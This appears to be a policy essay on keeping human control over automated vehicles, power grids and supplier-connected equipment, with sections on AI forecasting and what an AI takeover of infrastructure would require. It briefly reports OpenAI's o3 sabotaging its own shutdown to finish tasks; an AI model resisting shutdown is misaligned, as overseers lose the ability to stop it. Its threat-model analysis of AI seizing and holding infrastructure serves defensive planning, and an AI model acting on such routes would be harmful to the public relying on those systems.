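In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for a much wider range of automated vehicles, including some with no driver. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled the final vote for June, and approval then would normally bring the regulation into force in January 2027. The draft relies mostly on indirect control, requiring manufacturers to make a documented case that the vehicle is safe, submit to audits and tests, and report problems once it is on the road. It doesn't give a mayor or a police chief a way to halt a fleet.

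The United States doesn't approve new cars before they go on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. This power applies only after something has gone wrong, and Waymo's school bus recall showed that a recall may not end the problem. States decide whether a driverless service may operate, but they can't enforce vehicle safety standards that differ from the federal ones.

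Federal rules do not fully cover remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate the practice and began work on a bill to regulate it. His inquiry indicated that each company was deciding for itself how much connection delay was safe.

California has given its emergency services a more practical tool. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, they can order a company to clear an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The order still depends on the company's cooperation and network, but the law sets a deadline, which Article 14 does not.

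### Grid reliability standards

Grid operators have had clear authority for much longer. In the United States, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards, which federal regulators approve and enforce with fines. Certified operators can order a power plant to change its output or a utility to cut off customers. The recipient has to obey unless the order is physically impossible or would break the law, damage equipment or endanger people. Utilities must also be able to detect and cut off a supplier's remote connection to the more important control systems.

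These standards apply to organisations regardless of the software they use, so a utility can't excuse a violation by blaming an AI tool. But they mainly cover large power plants and high-voltage lines. They don't cover home inverters, even if one company can switch off several hundred thousand of them at once.

European rules do cover small devices. Since 2019, they have required new inverters of 800 watts or more to have an input port that can receive an instruction to stop output within five seconds. Grid companies have the right to specify equipment that would let them use the port remotely. Without that equipment, the manufacturer's internet connection may be the only working way to control the inverter remotely.

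### What suppliers can reach

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The report relied on two anonymous sources who didn't name the manufacturers, and Reuters couldn't establish how many devices the experts had examined.

If the report is accurate, some equipment contained radios that its documents did not mention. The fear is that somebody could use them to bypass a utility's firewall and switch off inverters or change their settings, which might cause a blackout. The report didn't show that anyone had tried this or had installed the radios for that purpose. A manufacturer might use the same radio in several products and carelessly leave it out of the paperwork.

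A case with no hidden radio is better evidence of supplier power. In November 2024, an unknown number of inverters in the United States and elsewhere stopped working after a remote shutdown from China, amid a commercial dispute between the manufacturer, Deye, and an American supplier, Sol-Ark. The shutdown showed that another party could disable devices the owners had bought.

At a large scale, the same ability would threaten the grid. Operators in continental Europe keep enough reserves to withstand the sudden loss of 3 GW, the output of 600,000 home systems of 5 kW each. Lithuania has passed a law to stop Chinese suppliers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. This removes one route to remote control, but hackers could still break into the servers of a supplier from a friendly country.

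In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport company, carried out a more careful investigation. It put two electric buses in a mine to isolate them from outside signals and examined their electronics. One was a new bus from the Chinese company Yutong, and the other was an older bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, and that this access extended to the system controlling the battery and power supply. The VDL bus couldn't receive updates remotely.

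Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but couldn't drive it remotely. It found no sign that Yutong had ever tried to stop one. Yutong said it obeyed local laws and used the data for maintenance and improvements.

A supplier's access to its vehicles comes from the update system, while its nationality affects who might put pressure on it. Many newspapers treated the Ruter case as a story about China, but Waymo has at least as much access to its cars, and many ordinary car makers can update theirs. Ruter can take a bus offline by removing its SIM card, but this also blocks useful corrections, including security fixes. It also planned to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates first.

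Infrastructure companies have faced a similar trade-off before. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that remote connections let them monitor and operate equipment from a distance, but also gave attackers new ways in.

### Why companies take people out

Labour costs give companies the most obvious reason to reduce human supervision. If 3,000 robotaxis were each on the road for 16 hours a day, drivers in the cars would have to work 48,000 hours a day. Waymo has 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, who together work 1,680 hours a day. At $25 an hour, the drivers would cost $1.2 million a day and the assistants $42,000. Waymo probably pays some of its assistants less than $25 an hour, since it is the only one of Markey's seven companies with assistants overseas.

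Speed matters more where the machine is competing with other machines. A grid battery owner who approved every trade would miss many of the price changes that make the battery profitable. A military commander who checks each target carefully will attack fewer in a day.

Competition makes it risky for one company to be more cautious than its rivals. *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026) argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor its effects on physical equipment. Lee runs Dragos, a security company that sells such monitoring, but the incentive he describes is real. Governments face it too. Some EU politicians defended the delay to the AI Act as a way to protect Europe's competitiveness.

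Liability can discourage people from intervening even when they are at the controls. Under the British Act, the "user-in-charge" of a car that is driving itself commits no offence through the way it drives, with some exceptions, such as failing to respond in time to a request to take over. This is fair, since nobody should be punished for software they were entitled to trust. But a person who grabs the wheel to avoid a crash becomes the driver again and is responsible for what happens next, so someone unsure whether the car has detected a cyclist has a legal reason not to intervene.

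The driver in a Wayve car remains responsible while the software drives. They therefore have a strong legal reason to step in, but they may also be legally at fault for a mistake they had two seconds to correct.

### What human approval costs

Removing people can make a service safer. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless trips with estimates for human drivers and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. If that is even roughly right, more pedestrians will be injured or killed under a rule that keeps such cars off the road. Making cars wait for approval can also cause problems, as it did for drivers in San Francisco during the blackout.

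The London Assembly doubts that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's streets. It heard from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there and who questioned the companies' claims. Driverless service can also be worse for some passengers, because the cars on trial in London can't carry wheelchairs and there would be no driver to help older or disabled people get in safely.

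Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more broadly that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendment delayed this problem without fixing it. Her objection has some force while companies lack standards that tell them how to comply. It is weaker for infrastructure because Article 14 requires only that people be able to step in, not that they approve every action. That costs much less, especially if one person can supervise many machines that seldom need help. The hard part is paying for enough people to cover the rare day when all the machines need help at once.

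### Keeping a way back

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky expect AI to gradually displace human labour in critical infrastructure. People would then rely on AI more and have fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications.

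This is a warning about depending on AI so heavily that it becomes hard to remove, and it applies even if no AI system misbehaves. It is partly a forecast, since grid operators could still do without most of the AI they are known to use.

They propose applying the methods that engineers and managers already use to bring new technology into critical systems, and doing so before AI is too deeply embedded to change cheaply. They address this proposal to federal and state governments as well as companies, and argue that the current surge in investment can cover the cost. The timing argument is persuasive, because keeping a manual control that already works costs far less than reinstalling one and training a new crew ten years after the last operator retired.

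HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance* calls on American security agencies to replace voluntary guidance with minimum requirements for AI agents. These include a documented human override for consequential decisions, a log of everything an agent does on its own, and isolation to limit the damage if someone hijacks the agent. Supervisors need the log because they can't overrule an action they don't know about.

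Microsoft has proposed building acceptance of human authority into AI models. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, released in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In Firlej and Taeihagh's terms, this is indirect control that protects direct control, because an off switch is of little use if the machine has learned to disable it.

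Microsoft's draft code is meant to prevent behaviour like that of OpenAI's o3, which sabotaged its own shutdown to finish some maths problems. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it released it, and intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Only tests can establish whether models will follow a shutdown rule under pressure. The code applies only to Microsoft's own models, and a utility would still need staff and equipment to keep operating after a model shut down as instructed.

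## When could machines take over control?

Three separate developments are moving at different speeds: machines making routine decisions, people losing the ability to run a system by hand, and an AI system seizing infrastructure and holding it. How urgently a utility needs staff and equipment that can operate without AI depends on which of these it is preparing for.

Machines already make routine decisions on power grids and in about 4,000 Waymo cars.

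People already can't run some systems by hand, such as those that balance a grid's frequency second by second. For slower work, how soon people lose the ability to do it manually depends on staffing. Suppose a utility stops training people to operate its substations manually. If careers last 30 years and its trained staff are evenly spread in age, it will lose half of them in 15 years. Its dependence on automation could become entrenched well before then, because skills fade and a few remaining experts can't cover a whole region in a storm.

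To seize and hold infrastructure, an AI system would have to meet five requirements at once, including an aim that conflicts with those of humans and a way to do repairs. Hacking skill can improve with each new model, but repairs depend on robots, factories and spare parts. Predicting when a takeover could happen therefore requires forecasting progress in both software and machinery, and forecasters have tended to get these wrong in opposite directions.

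### How past forecasts turned out

In his 1997 book *March of the Machines*, the British roboticist Kevin Warwick argued that a machine takeover was almost inevitable. He expected machines to become more intelligent than people, while commercial pressure and arms races gave them more autonomy. According to the book's blurb, robots would have the brain power of cats within five years and would be more intelligent than humans in 10 to 50 years. No robot in 2002 could get around a house or catch a mouse as well as a cat. The longer forecast remains open until 2047. Warwick's account of the pressures has proved more accurate than the dates, since companies do remove people to save money and armies do accept less checking to gain speed.

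Car companies' promises are easier to check because they included numbers. In 2018 Waymo planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars over two years starting in 2020, which it said would be enough for about a million trips a day. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Recent forecasts about AI software have mostly been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

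| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robots with the brain power of cats within five years | 1997 | None by 2002 |
| Up to 20,000 Waymo Jaguars by about 2022 | 2018 | About 4,000 Waymo cars of all kinds in October 2026 |
| Over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | No paying robotaxi passengers until 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem by about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2024 | AI apparently solved one in September 2026 |
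| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, by the end of 2026 (Todd's own forecast) | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |

The largest errors were in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Each of these famous problems carries a million-dollar reward. A solution seems to have come within a year, and the forecast suggests that most of the panel didn't expect one so soon, although the early solution alone doesn't make the 60% figure wrong. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027.

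Todd's review covers a short period in which progress sped up, and most of its measures concern software. He also looked at the wider economy, where most of the cautious forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Todd attributes part of his error to the way test scores rise. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Someone who expects another two percentage points every six months will predict 10% two years after the 2% score. If the score keeps doubling instead, it will be 32% by then. Early gains look small, so people who extend them in a straight line soon make predictions that are too low. Todd also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one.

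Forecasts for self-driving cars went wrong because a good demonstration looks closer to a finished product than it is. Suppose a prototype makes a serious mistake every 100 miles. A visitor who takes a ten-mile ride will probably notice nothing wrong. But if a commercial service must make no more than one every million miles, the company still has to cut the error rate tenfold four times. If each cut takes three years, the service is 12 years away.

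A forecast about a maths problem comes true the first time any model solves it, but a forecast about a fleet of cars comes true only when thousands of them work every day. Each additional car needs sensors, a parking place and somebody to clean it, while a company can copy a successful model at almost no cost.

Commercial incentives probably made the car forecasts less accurate, since predicting an early date attracts investors. But AI companies have the same incentive, and their leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, so the nature of the work seems to affect accuracy more than commercial incentives do.

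### What experts expect now

The newest surveys give dates that differ by decades. For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners between April and July 2026, most of them current or former American officials. The median respondent expected "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, by 2032. The median probability given for AI operating outside human control within ten years was 33%, but answers varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

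The researchers recruited these people through professional networks and got 111 completed surveys from 350 invitations, so people already worried about AI may be overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the work. The published wording also gives no minimum scale or duration for "outside human control", so a respondent could reasonably answer 90% with an agent that escapes a test for an afternoon in mind, or 1% with a permanent takeover in mind.

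The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, and puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's date for AGI is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks, in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

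The panel also considered how much harm AI might do. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these results from May and June:

| Event by the end of 2050 | Median expert's probability |
|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity, if AI progress is slow | 1% |
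| The same catastrophe, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |

Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Neither requires a machine with goals of its own, so a faulty program that caused a deadly blackout would count.

Some experts have since moved to earlier dates. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up AI research. The experts in a news article are not a representative sample, but Todd's results are a reason to take early dates more seriously than before and to doubt the panel's estimate of 2050. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model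 had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, which Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked a similar question about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

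An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The definitions give little reason for a gap of 69 years. The word "occupation" may make people think of replacing a surgeon or a plumber, and of all the obstacles to doing so.

Researchers can also ask people for the year by which an event will have reached a given probability, or for the probability that it will happen by a given year. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, calls these the fixed-probabilities and fixed-years framings. Both should lead to the same forecast, but people's answers tend to imply later dates under the fixed-years framing.

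The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. If the probability rises steadily between the published dates, it doesn't reach 50% until around 2057.

Even the panel's organisers misread one answer, and had to correct Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. They had treated 23% as the panel's probability of rapid AI progress, but the question asked forecasters what other panelists would choose. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress, would answer 23% even though their own probability of it is zero.

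Headlines add further errors. International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) covers a survey by MIT and the University of Queensland in which 272 experts estimated a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm within five years. The headline misreported this as one in five scientists thinking that AI could develop such capabilities. The survey's definition of "catastrophic" ranged from over a million deaths to $100 billion in losses, an amount that a single hurricane can cause.

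In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Tkeshelashvili describes respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but the median probability they gave for this was 33%.

None of these questions is about when an AI system could seize a power grid and keep it running. An AI system could meet a definition of AGI based on office work long before machines can do the repairs a grid needs, such as replacing a transformer.

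### What slows physical change

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that technologies which reshaped the world economy, such as domestic electricity and container shipping, each needed more than 50 years of continuous deployment at scale. This is a useful warning about forecasts that go straight from a research result to a new economy. It is less useful for predicting when machines might take control. Factories have used robots since 1961 and power grids have had automatic controls for even longer, so much of the 50 years may already have passed.

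#### Equipment that lasts for decades

A large transformer can last 40 years. If a utility replaces its transformers only when they wear out, and their ages are evenly spread, it replaces an eighth of them in five years. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year. Even if every new vehicle sold from tomorrow drove itself, replacing the existing ones would take about 18 years.

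Software updates avoid this delay where the equipment is already connected and has the necessary sensors and motors. A home inverter can get new instructions overnight, but a fitter has to add a motor to a hand-operated valve before software can control it.

#### Certification

Safety evidence takes time to collect because serious accidents are rare. If human drivers have accidents at a rate *r* per mile, an autonomous car must drive about 3/*r* miles without one to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for the research organisation RAND in 2016, when American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and arrived at 275 million miles without a death. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about two years, and a major software change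 could make new evidence necessary.

Regulators can accept other evidence, such as simulations and minor crashes, which accumulate much faster. But even correcting existing software can take a long time when mistakes could kill people. The Boeing 737 MAX, for example, stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months.

#### Factory output and robotaxi growth

Deloitte predicted that the world would have more than 5 million industrial robots by the end of 2025 and perhaps 5.5 million in 2026. Most are arms fixed to a factory floor, so they couldn't travel to repair a damaged power line. Humanoid robots are much rarer, with about 13,000 shipped in 2025 according to the research firm Omdia. Annual shipments would pass a million in 2032 if they doubled every year, or in 2029 if they tripled.

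Production numbers also don't show what the robots can do. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) describes humanoids as promising for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, but lists cost, complexity, energy efficiency, safety and the quality of training data as obstacles to wide use.

Robotaxis are growing faster than most heavy equipment. Waymo's public service reached 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The company reportedly wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). To reach 20,000 a year later, its fleet would have to double about every six months from its October size. Demand may not keep up. Waymo's California rides in September were only 50% higher than a year earlier, and rides for the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous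 quarter. Even 20,000 cars would be only one in every 14,500 American vehicles.

#### Repair crews

The people who install new equipment are often the same people who repair the old equipment. The United States has more than 100,000 workers who install and repair power lines, and their apprenticeships take years. A utility that wanted to automate its substations quickly would have to take crews away from other work or compete with neighbouring utilities for more workers. A storm can delay the whole programme, because crews restore power first.

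### Could AI shorten these delays?

AI can speed up the design of robots and train them in simulation, where they can practise thousands of repairs without breaking anything. It can also do paperwork, run connection studies and guide less experienced workers through repairs. That guidance would help with the shortage of crews before any robot could climb a tower. If robots eventually did most of the work of building robots, each generation could help build a more numerous one, and output would grow much faster than in an industry that has to recruit people.

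Factory output can rise quickly without AI. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling production every year on average. Forecasters who treat today's robot output as a fixed limit could therefore repeat the mistake others made with maths tests.

But AI doesn't speed up every step equally. If it makes a share *a* of a project *s* times as fast, the project takes

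(1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*

of its original time. Suppose a transformer takes 24 months from order to delivery, of which six are design and paperwork. If AI does those ten times as fast, delivery still takes 18.6 months. An infinitely fast AI would save only another 0.6 months, unless it also sped up the manufacturing or helped to build more factories.

More factories would help, but they need land, machine tools, steel and permits, and a shortage of one part can hold up the rest. The wartime expansion also had a government that placed the orders and millions of people who wanted it to succeed. An AI system preparing a takeover couldn't count on similar help.

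Faster deployment could also make a takeover harder, because people might use the same robots to repair grids, restore manual controls and build spare transformers. Whether it helps machines hold infrastructure depends on who controls the new equipment, which production figures don't measure.

### Signs that can be measured

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found respondents split on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Control of infrastructure is easier to track because much of it leaves records. These measures would show change in particular systems, though most have no published value yet:

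| Sign | Latest value | A change that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles per remote assistant | About 43 at Waymo in February 2026 | A large rise, especially if help takes longer to arrive |
| Stops with remote assistance | 4.9 per 1,000 miles at Waymo in California, third quarter of 2026 | A sustained fall |
| Share of grid actions taken without a person's approval | No published value | AI makes switching or dispatch decisions that operators used to make |
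| Time a utility can run manually | No general published value | Shorter times in successive drills |
| Share of repairs done by robots | No published value | Robots finish unplanned repairs with no crew on site |
| Time an AI system can hold physical equipment against defenders | No published test | Any success that lasts for days |

If Waymo keeps 43 cars per assistant, a fleet of 20,000 will need about 465 assistants on duty. If it keeps only 70 on duty, each will have about 286 cars. The higher ratio could mean that the cars have become more capable or that the company is accepting longer waits, so a second measure is needed to tell which.

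According to Hubbard's figures from California, Waymo had 161,824 stops with remote assistance in the third quarter. The rate per mile was the same as in the second quarter, although mileage had risen by 18%. Waymo had told Senator Markey that requests grow more slowly than mileage. The figures don't necessarily contradict this, because the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers and a single quarter is a short time. But the data don't yet show any decline in how much help Waymo's cars need per mile.

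For the grid, a useful measure would cover only the kinds of decisions that human operators made ten years ago, such as switching a line or ordering a plant to run, and would give more weight to those that affect more customers. If it counted every automatic action, the share taken without human approval would be close to 100% and would hardly change, because relays and inverters act on their own all the time. New York's inventories of AI in utilities could be a starting point.

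A utility can only find out how long it could run manually by trying. It could take one substation off remote control for a day, leaving the automatic safety equipment working, and then try a district for three days. It should also report how many people the test took, because a utility that lasts three days by calling in retired engineers from across the state is in a weaker position than one that does it with its normal shift.

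Repairs also need a strict definition. The relevant measure for a takeover is the share of repairs that robots complete from diagnosis to reconnection, including after storms. A drone that photographs a broken insulator has only inspected it, and a robot that replaces the insulator while a crew sets up the site has done only part of the repair. Utilities already log their repairs, so they could start recording this share at little cost.
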